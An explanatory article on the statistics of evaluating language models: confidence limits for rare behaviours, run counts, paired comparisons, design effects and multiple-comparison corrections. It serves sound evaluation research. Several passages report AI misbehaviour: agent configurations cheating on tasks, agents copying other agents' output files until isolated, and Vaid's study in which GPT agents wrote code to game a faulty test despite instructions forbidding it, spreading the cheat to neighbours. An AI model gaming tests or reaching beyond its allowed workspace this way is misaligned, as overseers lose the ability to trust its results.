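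The Wilson interval gives an upper limit of 3.7% for the same result because it splits the 5% risk of error between two sides, while the rule of three puts it all on one. Some researchers use the name "rule of three" for a limit with lower confidence. *SignalCount* (2026), a system that estimates how many records match a description, applies the rule at the 90% level, which would give an upper limit of about 2.3% after 100 clean runs.

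The same formula gives the number of runs it takes to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) writes it as log(0.05) / log(1 − p), rounded up:

| True rate | Chance that 100 runs show no case | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | under 0.01% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
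| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 29,956 |

At $10 per run, as in the earlier agent task example, looking for a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs would cost $2,990 per configuration, and looking for one that occurs in 0.1% would cost almost $30,000. After 299 clean runs, the researchers can say that the rate is probably below 1%, but not that it is zero. A configuration that cheats in 0.5% of runs would have a 22% chance of producing 299 clean runs.

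Researchers can also mistake a lack of data for a change in behaviour. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes how this happened in its own project on how models behave when a tool occasionally fails. At the three lowest failure rates, a first analysis found no tool failures in any of 90 groups of trials. On a graph, this looks the same as the effect fading as failures become rarer, but the models never had a failure to respond to. The study recommends checking the number of events in each group before interpreting such a curve.

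Very rare behaviours matter because vendors' models handle huge numbers of requests. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs would probably not appear in 100 test runs, but it would occur about 100 times a day in a service that handles a million daily requests. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur too often to ignore after release.

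Some methods estimate the rate of a rare failure more efficiently than repeating the same test. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that pauses generation at intervals and gives more of the remaining runs to unfinished answers that look likely to end in the failure. It then corrects for this oversampling when estimating the rate. The method uses the model's internal representations to judge which answers are likely to fail, and vendors of closed models don't normally provide these to outside researchers.

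### The majority of three runs

Studies that run each prompt three times often report the majority result, so two refusals and one answer become "refuses". If the true refusal rate is 70%, the majority is a refusal in 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78% of such studies. The other 22% would report "answers".

| True refusal rate | 1 run | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
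| 55% | 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Taking the majority result across runs helps most when a configuration already behaves fairly consistently, and very little when its refusal rate is near 50%. It also discards the rate, so configurations that refuse 55% and 95% of the time can receive the same label. Reporting the number of refusals keeps this information and takes no more space in a table.

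*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often a few runs give the same label as many runs. Four open models, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters, were given 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, and another model labelled the answers as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 answers.

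For one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen drew small samples from the 20 answers and compared the sample's majority label with the majority of all 20:

| Answers sampled | Agreement with the majority of all 20 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 95.1% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 97.8% |

Three answers were enough to pass 95%, which led to a recommendation of at least three runs per prompt. The abstract of the October 2026 revision replaces this threshold with advice that depends on temperature, although the conclusion still recommends three runs. At temperature 0, a single answer matched the majority of the five answers at that temperature 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1, a single answer matched the majority 90.3% of the time, and three answers did so 94.8% of the time. Miller nevertheless advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

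The 95% is an average over requests, most of which are easy to classify. In the underlying data, 68% of requests received the same label all 20 times, so a single answer always matched. On the remaining requests, a single answer must have matched only about 77% of the time to give the 92.5% average, and three answers about 85%. Requests for copyrighted text were especially unstable, and their most common label covered only 57% of answers on average. The question about cleaning products, which drew both answers and refusals, is more like these requests than the easy ones.

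The test of agreement was also fairly lenient, because the small samples were drawn from the same 20 answers that determined the "true" majority, so each sample was partly compared with itself. Some of the measured instability came from the labelling. For 9 Qwen 2.5 requests, the judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave different labels to five identical answers.

Larsen's results are good evidence against relying on one run, at least at ordinary temperatures, but they don't support a general rule of using three. The number of runs required depends on how many prompts lie near a model's borderline between refusing and answering. That number varied even among the four small models, with 18% of requests to Gemma 3 12B receiving more than one label and 27% of those to Llama. A frontier model may reason for thousands of tokens, sit behind a separate classifier and have a different borderline. Larsen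 lists larger and closed models as an open question. The study also used harmful requests, so it can't show how stable models are on harmless ones.

*Not the Same Protector* (2026) tested the closed models Claude, Gemini and GPT on a single scenario, with 30 runs per condition. When a feature appeared in all 30 responses, the Wilson interval for its rate was 88.6% to 100%, and when it appeared in none, the interval was 0% to 11.4%. These intervals apply only to that scenario, as the paper notes.

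### What a single case proves

One run is enough to prove that a behaviour, such as cheating, can occur in a configuration. No number of clean runs can prove that it never occurs. For some purposes one case is all that matters, since someone who wants a harmful answer can keep asking until the model provides one. Among the 454 combinations of request and model in which Larsen saw at least one fully compliant answer, the median expected number of attempts needed to get one was two.

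The proof depends on an accurate record of the run. A grader may have mislabelled an ordinary shortcut as cheating, or a fallback model may have produced the response instead of the model being tested. When there is only one case, it is worth having a person read the whole transcript.

Small samples can also rule out some rates. If vendor A said that its thinking configuration refused the cleaning question less than 10% of the time, three refusals in three runs would be strong evidence against that, because if the claim were true, this would happen less than once in a thousand such tests. This works only if the researchers planned the three runs and would have reported any result. When a user posts a transcript of a model cheating, nobody knows how many uneventful conversations went unposted, so the transcript shows that the model can cheat but not how often.

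## How many runs a comparison between models or modes needs

In the invented study, vendor A's model refused the cleaning question in all three runs with extended thinking and in none of its three standard runs. This is the largest difference possible with three runs per side, but it isn't statistically significant by the usual threshold. If thinking had no effect, the three refusals would be equally likely to fall in any of the 20 possible sets of three runs. Two of those sets, the three thinking runs and the three standard runs, give a split this extreme, so the chance of one is 2 in 20, or 0.10. This is the *p-value* from Fisher's exact test, the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two configurations behave alike. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, but with three runs per side, Fisher's test can't give one below 0.10.

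Barnard's test, a less common alternative that doesn't treat the total number of refusals as fixed, gives a p-value of 0.03 for the same result. But neither test accounts for the fact that vendor A stands out only because of this result.

With four runs per side, only 4 of 4 refusals against 0 of 4 is significant at the 0.05 level on Fisher's test (p = 0.03). Even if the true refusal rates were 90% and 10%, only 43% of studies this size would reach significance.

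### Sample sizes for two rates

Researchers can work out how many runs they need before they start. For true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent runs per side is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, so the study would detect the difference four times out of five. The square brackets contain the noise from both configurations. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

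| True rates | Runs per side | Cost of both sides at $10 per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% and 70% | 21 | $420 |
| 20% and 40% | 79 | $1,580 |
| 10% and 20% | 197 | $3,940 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | $7,700 |
| 1% and 3% | 766 | $15,320 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 | $31,240 |

Like the usual interval formula, this one is least accurate for small samples. Fisher's test is more conservative and would need about 91 runs per side to tell 20% from 40%, compared with 79 under this formula. Rates near zero are less noisy than rates near 50%, so separating 1% from 3% takes 766 runs per side, while separating 50% from 52% would take about 9,800.

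A study that is too small can also mislead when it finds a significant difference. Suppose the true rates are 50% and 60%. With 20 runs per side, the chance of a significant result is about 10%. The observed difference must be at least about 31 points to be significant, so any significant result is at least three times the size of the true difference. About one in 20 of these significant results would also be in the wrong direction.

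*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, calculated that three earlier studies, which used five runs per condition, had 15% to 23% statistical power to detect large effects. On one set of queries, ten runs gave 43% to 63% power, and reaching 80% took 15 to 25 runs.

The number of runs a comparison needs depends on the size of the difference it is trying to detect. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index of model capabilities at maximum effort and 35 at low effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 57. The index combines several kinds of score, but if it were a simple success rate, 70 runs per side would be enough to detect the difference between Opus's two effort levels. Detecting the one-point difference between Opus at maximum effort and Astra would take more than 38,000 runs per side.

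### Comparing prompt by prompt

The formula above treats the two sets of runs as unrelated. In a *paired comparison*, researchers give both configurations the same prompts and compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose they run 100 prompts once in each mode, and the model refuses 30 with thinking and 20 without. Those totals could come from very different patterns:

| | Mostly the same prompts refused | Refusals unrelated |
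| --- | --- | --- |
| Only thinking refused | 12 | 24 |
| Only standard refused | 2 | 14 |
| Both refused | 18 | 6 |
| Neither refused | 68 | 56 |
| Paired p-value | 0.01 | 0.14 |

These p-values come from the sign test, which ignores the prompts on which the two modes agree. If thinking has no effect, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split of 12 to 2 would be unusual for a coin, but 24 to 14 would not. An unpaired test uses only the totals, 30 and 20, and gives a p-value of about 0.10 in both cases.

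Pairing helps if the two configurations tend to respond alike to the same prompts. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks. With a correlation of 0.5, telling a 50% rate from a 60% rate takes 193 prompts, run once in each configuration, instead of 385 independent runs per configuration. Pairing requires no extra runs, so there is hardly ever a reason to give two models different prompts.

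Very small differences are hard to detect even with paired comparisons. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested a sample-size formula for paired yes-or-no scores in simulation and found that it gave 79.6% to 82.7% power, against a target of 80%. It then compared seven pairs of small open models whose benchmark scores were within 2 points of each other. Six of the pairs were indistinguishable under all four versions of the paired test. For the seventh, one version gave a p-value of 0.049 and another gave 0.054, so a claim that those two models differ would be weak because it would depend on which test was used to apply the usual 0.05 threshold.

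### More prompts or more repeats

Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts in a paired comparison of models A and B when each prompt may have several runs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A / K_A + σ²_B / K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the true difference between the models and K is the number of runs per prompt. The σ² terms are run noise, the variation between a model's repeated answers to one prompt. The ω² term is prompt noise, the variation in the true difference from prompt to prompt. It would be zero if thinking raised a model's refusal rate by exactly 10 points on every prompt, and large if thinking raised the rate by 60 points on some prompts and lowered it on others. More runs per prompt reduce run noise but not prompt noise.

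In Miller's first example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 prompts, with no run noise and an ω² of 1/9. Miller gets the 1/9 by assuming that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. This seems to be a slip, because a correlation of 0.5 makes ω² equal to 1/12, which reduces the requirement to 727 prompts. 969 prompts is right for a correlation of one third, which is still within the range Anthropic reports.

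Miller's second example has 198 prompts, with run noise of 1/6 for each model and ω² again at 1/9. The *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true difference that the study has an 80% chance of detecting, falls as the researchers add repeats:

| Runs per prompt, each model | Total runs | Minimum detectable effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 396 | 13.3 points |
| 2 | 792 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 1,980 | 8.4 |
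| 10 | 3,960 | 7.6 |
| 50 | 19,800 | 6.8 |
| No limit | – | 6.6 |

Miller gives minimum detectable effects of 13.2 and 7.5 for one and ten runs, both slightly too low. Going from one run to ten nearly halves the minimum detectable effect, but going to 50 takes another 15,840 runs and lowers it by less than a point. Repeats stop helping once the run noise divided by K is small compared with ω².

New prompts reduce both kinds of noise, so they are a better use of the same number of runs than repeats. With 3,960 runs, the researchers could use 1,980 different prompts once per model instead of 198 prompts ten times, and the minimum detectable effect would be 4.2 points instead of 7.6. Repeats make sense when prompts are scarce, as with GPQA Diamond, which has only 198 questions. Epoch AI runs most models on it 16 times, which brings the minimum detectable effect down to 7.2 points on Miller's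 assumptions. Epoch AI's charts show one standard error on each side of the score, an interval about half as wide as a 95% interval.

Repeats also make sense when prompts are expensive to produce. The most efficient number of runs per prompt is:

K = √[(σ²_A + σ²_B) / ω² × cost of a new prompt / cost of one run of each model]

In Miller's example, the two models' combined run noise is three times the prompt noise. If an agent task costs $200 to build and running both models on it once costs $20, the best K is √(3 × 10), or between five and six. If a new prompt costs no more to create than to run once on both models, the best K is below two, and researchers should spend nearly all their budget on new prompts. They still need repeats to learn whether a model's answer to a particular prompt is stable.

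In some agent studies, each additional sample is much larger than a prompt. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), models revised the harness they used to play the games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark for agents. The study followed 27 independent series of revisions and compared the final harness in each with the one it started from. The changes in score had a standard deviation of 11.92 points, so 27 series were enough to detect an average gain of about 6.4 points. Detecting an average gain of 3 points would take 124 series. Testing every version of each harness ten times instead of once would have cost about $145,000 more and added no new series.

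### How large the two kinds of noise are

Miller's variances are made up for illustration. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured real ones across more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, run noise was usually larger than prompt noise, so averaging over repeated runs helped a good deal. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives the smallest observed difference that reaches a p-value of 0.05 for typical models that solve about half of the problems:

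| Method | Difference needed |
| --- | --- |
| Unpaired, one run per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 8 |
| Paired, one run per problem | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2 to 4 |

These figures are significance thresholds, not minimum detectable effects. If the true difference equals the threshold, a study will detect it only about half the time. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 1.4 times the threshold, or roughly 16 points for the weakest method and 3 to 6 for the strongest.

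The gain from averaging is larger when the two models are closely related. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two versions of a model that had started training from the same point. The standard error from prompt noise was about a sixth of that from run noise, so averaging over 36 runs would reduce the total noise to about a quarter of its single-run level. Two effort levels of one snapshot are also closely related, so repeated runs may be effective there too.

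Temperature affects the balance between run noise and prompt noise. On CRUXEval, a test of how well models understand code, run noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and prompt noise was larger at 0.2, but the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature to get steadier answers may therefore just replace run noise with prompt noise, which repeated runs can't remove.

It isn't clear that any of this carries over to refusals or cheating, since Wang used only tests with correct answers. Wang explains the low prompt noise by saying that models with similar training find the same questions hard. But vendors decide separately what their models should refuse, so one model might refuse most questions about locks and another most questions about medicines, which would make prompt noise large. Run noise may also be smaller, since most of the harmful requests in Larsen's test got the same label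 every time. New prompts are therefore probably worth even more for comparing refusals between vendors than Wang's results suggest.

Researchers can settle this with a pilot study, for example by running 50 prompts five times in each configuration and calculating the difference in refusal rates for each prompt. The variance of those differences overstates ω² because averages of five runs still contain some run noise, so they need to subtract (σ²_A + σ²_B) / 5. When Wang left out this kind of correction on the MATH500 problems, with five runs each, the estimate of prompt noise was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

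### What 50 or 100 prompts can show

Wang also found a convenient shortcut. With one run per question, the standard error of the difference between two models is usually about √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is a model's score and n is the number of questions. For models that score near 50%, this gives:

| Questions | Gap ranked correctly 80% of the time | Gap detected with 80% power at 5% significance |
| --- | --- | --- |
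| 50 | 6 points | 20 points |
| 100 | 4 | 14 |
| 250 | 3 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4 |

The middle column's standard is much easier to meet, since a coin toss would rank two models correctly half the time. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) used published results for hundreds of models to test small subsets of well-known benchmarks. It directly measured the smallest gap on the full benchmark at which a subset ranked two models correctly at least 80% of the time. With one popular method of choosing questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, that gap was 16 points for 10 questions, 4 points for 100 and 1 point for 1,000. The gaps for 100 and 1,000 questions match the shortcut.

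Some methods of choosing questions beat random selection when the subset was very small, but random selection did about as well with about 250 or more questions. Small subsets were least useful for comparing models of similar strength. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, 51% of pairs were within 5 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Subsets of 25 questions could not reliably rank them.

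Artificial Analysis mainly repeats the current tests in its *Intelligence Benchmarking* that have few questions. It runs the 3,000 questions of its knowledge test and the 1,000 of HLE-Diamond once, the 132 coding tasks of FrontierCode three times, and a set of 40 physics problems five times. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 4 points on both HLE-Diamond and FrontierCode. By Wang's shortcut, a significant lead is about 3 points on HLE-Diamond, and between 5 and 7 points on FrontierCode, depending on how much of the noise the three repeats remove. Claude's lead is therefore probably significant on HLE-Diamond but probably not on FrontierCode.

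Researchers also have to decide whether they care about questions outside the test. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes how the company checks whether different hosts serve the same open model equally well. The company runs a 500-task test three times, a 250-question test ten times and a 25-question test 25 times. Increasing the last test from ten repeats to 25 should make its interval about 40% narrower. The 95% intervals come only from the variation between repeats, so they leave out prompt noise. That is reasonable for checking whether a host reproduces a model's results on these questions, but not for a claim about how two vendors' models handle household chemistry in general.

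### Does thinking change one vendor's model more than another's?

To learn whether thinking changes vendor A's refusals more than vendor B's, researchers have to estimate the interaction between vendor and thinking setting:

(A thinking − A standard) − (B thinking − B standard)

The noise in all four rates adds up, so if each rate comes from m runs with variance v per run, the variance of the interaction is 4v/m. A simple contrast between two configurations has a variance of 2v/m, so matching its precision takes twice as many runs in each configuration. There are also twice as many configurations, so the total number of runs is four times as large. If the interaction is half the size of the simple effect, detecting it as reliably takes another four times as many runs, or sixteen times the total for the simple contrast.

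| Question | True rates, standard to thinking | Runs per configuration | Total runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does thinking change A? | A: 50% to 60% | 385 | 770 |
| Does it change A more than B, by 10 points? | A: 50% to 60%, B: 50% to 50% | 778 | 3,112 |
| Does it change A more than B, by 5 points? | A: 50% to 60%, B: 50% to 55% | 3,101 | 12,404 |

Planning for an interaction of half the size is realistic, because a setting that affects one vendor's model will often have some effect on the other's. At $10 per run, the runs in the last row would cost about $124,000. Using the same prompts in all four configurations lowers these figures, as it does for a simple contrast.

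Testing each vendor separately, a common shortcut, doesn't show that thinking affects their models differently, even if the effect is significant for A but not for B. Suppose that with thinking, refusals rise from 40 to 55 out of 100 for vendor A and from 40 to 50 for vendor B, and that all runs are independent. Only A's rise is significant (p = 0.03, against 0.15 for B). But the two rises differ by 5 points with a standard error of about 10, and a gap like that would be unremarkable if thinking affected both models equally.

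### How many comparisons the researchers made

A study of five vendors in three modes has 15 configurations, which form 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs. If all 15 behaved identically and the researchers tested every pair at the 5% level, they should expect about five significant differences by chance. If they also tested every pair for differences in verdicts and cheating, they would make 315 comparisons and should expect about 16 significant differences by chance.

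The chance of at least one false positive is harder to calculate because each configuration appears in several comparisons, so the tests are not independent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four identical models, which make six pairs. In the simulation, 19% of studies found at least one false difference. The rate would be 26% if the six tests were independent, and the intended rate was 5%.

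The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 105 pairs, a difference would need a p-value below 0.05/105, or about 0.0005. Holm's method gives the same protection and finds at least as many differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/105, the next smallest with 0.05/104, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Researchers who are only looking for leads might prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the differences they report.

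Mandujano Reyes also tried the corrections on real results from six small open models on the same 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three lost significance under a different but equally defensible analysis, where its p-value was 0.0034 and the threshold was 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with a single test of whether the models differ at all, and comparing pairs only if they do.

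Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of runs each comparison needs. Telling 50% from 60% takes 385 runs per side for a single comparison and about 920 if it is one of 105. If researchers care only about whether thinking changes refusals within each vendor, they have five comparisons, and each needs 573 runs per side. The smaller correction is valid only if they choose the five before they see the results. If they look through all 105 pairs and then report the five most interesting ones, they still need to correct for 105 comparisons.

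*Preregistration* lets readers check which decisions the researchers made before seeing any results. Before the first run, the researchers publish a dated plan that lists the configurations, prompts, number of runs, definition of a refusal, main comparisons and statistical tests. They should also specify how they will count blank replies and answers from fallback models.

The plan should also fix when data collection stops. Researchers who check their results after each of five equal batches, and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, will find a difference about 14% of the time when none exists. Some methods allow early looks by using stricter thresholds, but researchers have to choose one in advance.

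Researchers can still follow up a surprising result. The invented study started with no prediction that vendor A would stand out, and its nine configurations make 36 pairs, so the result of 3 of 3 against 0 of 3 is best treated as a lead. A new study could name that one comparison in its plan and test it with fresh runs and fresh prompts, without correcting for the other 35 pairs. The new analysis would have to exclude the original six runs, because they are the reason for choosing this comparison.

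## Why a thousand runs may count as only a few observations

Suppose the researchers in the invented study can run vendor A's thinking configuration another 100 times. They could ask the question about cleaning products 100 more times, or ask 100 different questions about household chemistry once each. Either way, they would get a refusal rate accurate to about 10 percentage points, but in the first case the rate would apply only to the cleaning products question.

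The interval and sample-size formulas for separate runs assume that the runs are *independent*, meaning that one result doesn't help predict another once we know the true rate. Repeated runs of the cleaning question can be independent if the claim is only about that question, but not if it is about household chemistry, because a model that has refused the question nine times will probably refuse it a tenth time.

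### The design effect

The *design effect* measures how much information this costs. If each prompt has m runs, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt, then:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. The correlation is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 if every prompt has the same refusal rate, and 1 if each prompt always gets the same response. If a model refuses half of the prompts 85% of the time and the other half 15% of the time, the correlation is about 0.5.

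With 10 prompts, 10 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 100 runs amount to about 18 independent observations. Here are some other ways to divide up the runs at the same correlation:

| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Total runs | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 18 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
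| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 runs of the same ten prompts adds the equivalent of less than two independent observations. The total can't exceed 20, which is the number of prompts divided by the correlation between runs of the same prompt. If the prompts' true rates are evenly spread, as Miller assumes, that correlation is one third, so each prompt can count as at most three observations. Refusals may be more strongly correlated, because they were mostly stable in Larsen's test.

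Ignoring the correlation makes intervals too narrow. If 50 of the 100 runs end in refusal, the usual formula gives 50% plus or minus 10 points, but an effective sample of 18 gives plus or minus 23. Researchers can account for the correlation without knowing its value by calculating a refusal rate for each prompt and treating those ten rates as the data, which is how Miller recommends handling repeated answers. With only ten rates, the multiplier should be 2.26 instead of 1.96, which widens the interval to about plus or minus 27 points. This method fails with a single prompt, because researchers can't estimate how much prompts differ from one rate.

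Different questions can also be correlated with each other. Many reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, first treating every question as independent and then allowing for the groups. The last column follows from the ratio between the two:

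| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Increase in standard error | Effective number of questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 times | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in ten languages | 1.88 times | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 times | about 2,890 |

Tests of behaviour have the same problem when researchers write ten scenarios and then produce ten variations of each. Unless they know that models respond differently to the variations, they should calculate their intervals from the ten scenarios.

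### One wording, many questions

Even a study with hundreds of unrelated questions may put all of them in the same template. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested how much the template matters for small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It used five versions of the prompt for each of five benchmarks, with 500 examples per version. One version put the instruction and the list of possible labels before the text and asked for the answer after it. Three others kept the instruction next to the question.

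Moving the instruction lowered accuracy for all five of the main models on both tests of short texts, by 6 to 47 points. These are the results for SST-2, in which models decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative:

| Model | Instruction next to the question | Instruction moved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 92.3% | 48.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.1% | 86.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.7% | 83.2% |
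| Mistral-7B | 88.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.2% | 62.0% |

Gemma leads Llama by 8 points in the first column and trails it by 13 in the second. A study that used only one of these templates would have reported a narrow interval because it had 500 examples, and readers could not have known that another reasonable template reversed the ranking.

Some of the drop may come from the scoring. Mistral's 43.4% is worse than guessing between two labels, which suggests the scorer couldn't recognize some of its answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee found a similar fault elsewhere in their work. When they asked models to reason step by step on a science test, accuracy seemed to fall from at least 70% to below 20%, mostly because the scorer looked for the answer in the wrong place.

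Frontier models may not be this sensitive. The effect also depended on the task. On the two reasoning benchmarks, moving the instruction changed accuracy by no more than about 6 points in either direction. Larger models did not vary consistently less across wordings, though ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship with size. For a frontier model, the practical response is to test several wordings, which needn't take more runs. Researchers who planned five runs of each question can instead run it once in each of five wordings. If one model refuses more often than another in all five, the difference probably doesn't depend on one particular wording.

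### Runs that influence each other

Separate runs can also affect one another, sometimes by accident. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents analyse the same stock market data independently. In early trials, some agents found other agents' output files and copied them, so Gao and Xiao isolated each agent in its own container.

Later in the study, the researchers showed 150 agents the five reports that AI reviewers had rated highest. Among agents that settled on the same kind of measure, the spread of estimates fell by 80% to 99%, mostly because agents imitated the reports. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Agreement among agents is much weaker evidence when they have all read the same reports.

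Other studies examine the interaction itself. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) put eight copies of one model into a simulated committee that divided up a budget. Each copy had a private briefing, and they talked in pairs over 30 rounds. Before and after the discussions, each copy answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. With the main model, Alibaba's Qwen3-122B, answers shifted more than in committees that had the same briefings but never talked, by about 0.18 points per personality trait in both scenarios. Zheng and colleagues treated each committee as one observation, so in each scenario they compared 8 committees with 5, rather than 64 agents with 40. The differences were still significant (p = 0.0008 and p = 0.004).

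However, conversation may not be the main cause. When each copy wrote about as much over 30 rounds without a partner, about three quarters of the shift still occurred. The remaining difference between talking and writing alone was not significant in either scenario.

A shift in the average also doesn't show that agents in the same committee resemble each other. The correlation within committees measures this directly, and it ranged from −0.08 to 0.13 across two scenarios and two conditions. At the top of that range, the design effect for eight agents is about 1.9, so a committee provides about as much information as four independent agents. Treating each committee as a single observation is therefore cautious, but sensible with so few committees to estimate the correlation from.

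The dependence is much stronger when agents can copy a cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating by writing code just to satisfy the test. In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, nearly all running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. In each network, Vaid made one agent cheat in every round and 64 others submit honest code. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

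Vaid counts 9,167 agents in this experiment, but these are 2,292 agents from only 12 networks, counted once in each of four rounds. This matters most for comparisons between networks. Cheating reached 34% in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also linked to one another. With 500 independent agents in each group, a gap this size would have a p-value of about 0.006. But Vaid correctly says the design had little power to detect this difference.

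The networks also worked on only two programming problems. On the first, where honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the rounds. On the second, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. If the runs were independent, the rule of three would put the cheating rate on that problem below 0.1%. But for programming problems in general, these runs provide only two observations of how far cheating spreads, and the two are very different.

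Vaid's other experiments provide better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating, because they covered more problems and gave separate agents records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. Raising that number from zero to one increased the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

### Models and vendors as observations

The same reasoning applies to models. Two snapshots from one vendor may share training data, methods and safety policies, so testing the second adds less information than testing an unrelated model. Zheng and colleagues repeated their main comparison on five more models, each from a different developer, and the average shift was positive in all five. If each model counts as one observation, regardless of the number of agents, this is like getting five heads in five coin tosses. The p-value is 0.03 if the test was only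 for an increase and 0.06 if a decrease would also have counted.

A much larger study shows how few observations a claim about vendors can have. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games from economics and game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better by betraying the other. The study has 51,906 trials, of which 7,668 are of the ten games that measure cooperation. The table shows the cooperation rates of each developer's models, with a simple average over the models:

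| Developer | Models | Lowest | Highest | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 6 | 39.3% | 71.5% | 60% |
| Alibaba | 1 | 49.4% | 49.4% | 49% |
| Mistral | 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 38% |
| Google | 6 | 8.3% | 56.8% | 35% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 31.0% | 36.6% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 8 | 1.5% | 53.7% | 30% |
| Meta | 1 | 19.9% | 19.9% | 20% |

Affonso says that formal tests of differences between providers would be underpowered, and reports none. That caution is a better guide than the paper's claim that the provider is "the dominant predictor" of cooperation. In these figures, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variation between models. If the seven developers' names were shuffled at random among the 25 models, they would account for 25% on average, and for 40% or more about one time in eight. Three of the developers have only one model each, so the developer's effect can't be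 separated from the model's.

The choice of snapshots can also reverse a ranking of vendors. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 8%, so a study of those two would have ranked OpenAI as more cooperative. A study of the later GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash would have ranked Google as more cooperative, with 57% to OpenAI's 1.5%.

Anthropic's results look more consistent. Its four larger models, versions 4.5 and 4.6 of Sonnet and Opus, cooperated 69% to 72% of the time, more than any of the other 21 models. But these four are closely related, so they probably count as fewer than four observations. Affonso suggests that the cause may be constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models on a written set of principles, but acknowledges that the study can't establish this. Only one company in the comparison represents that method, and adding more Claude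 models would not change that.

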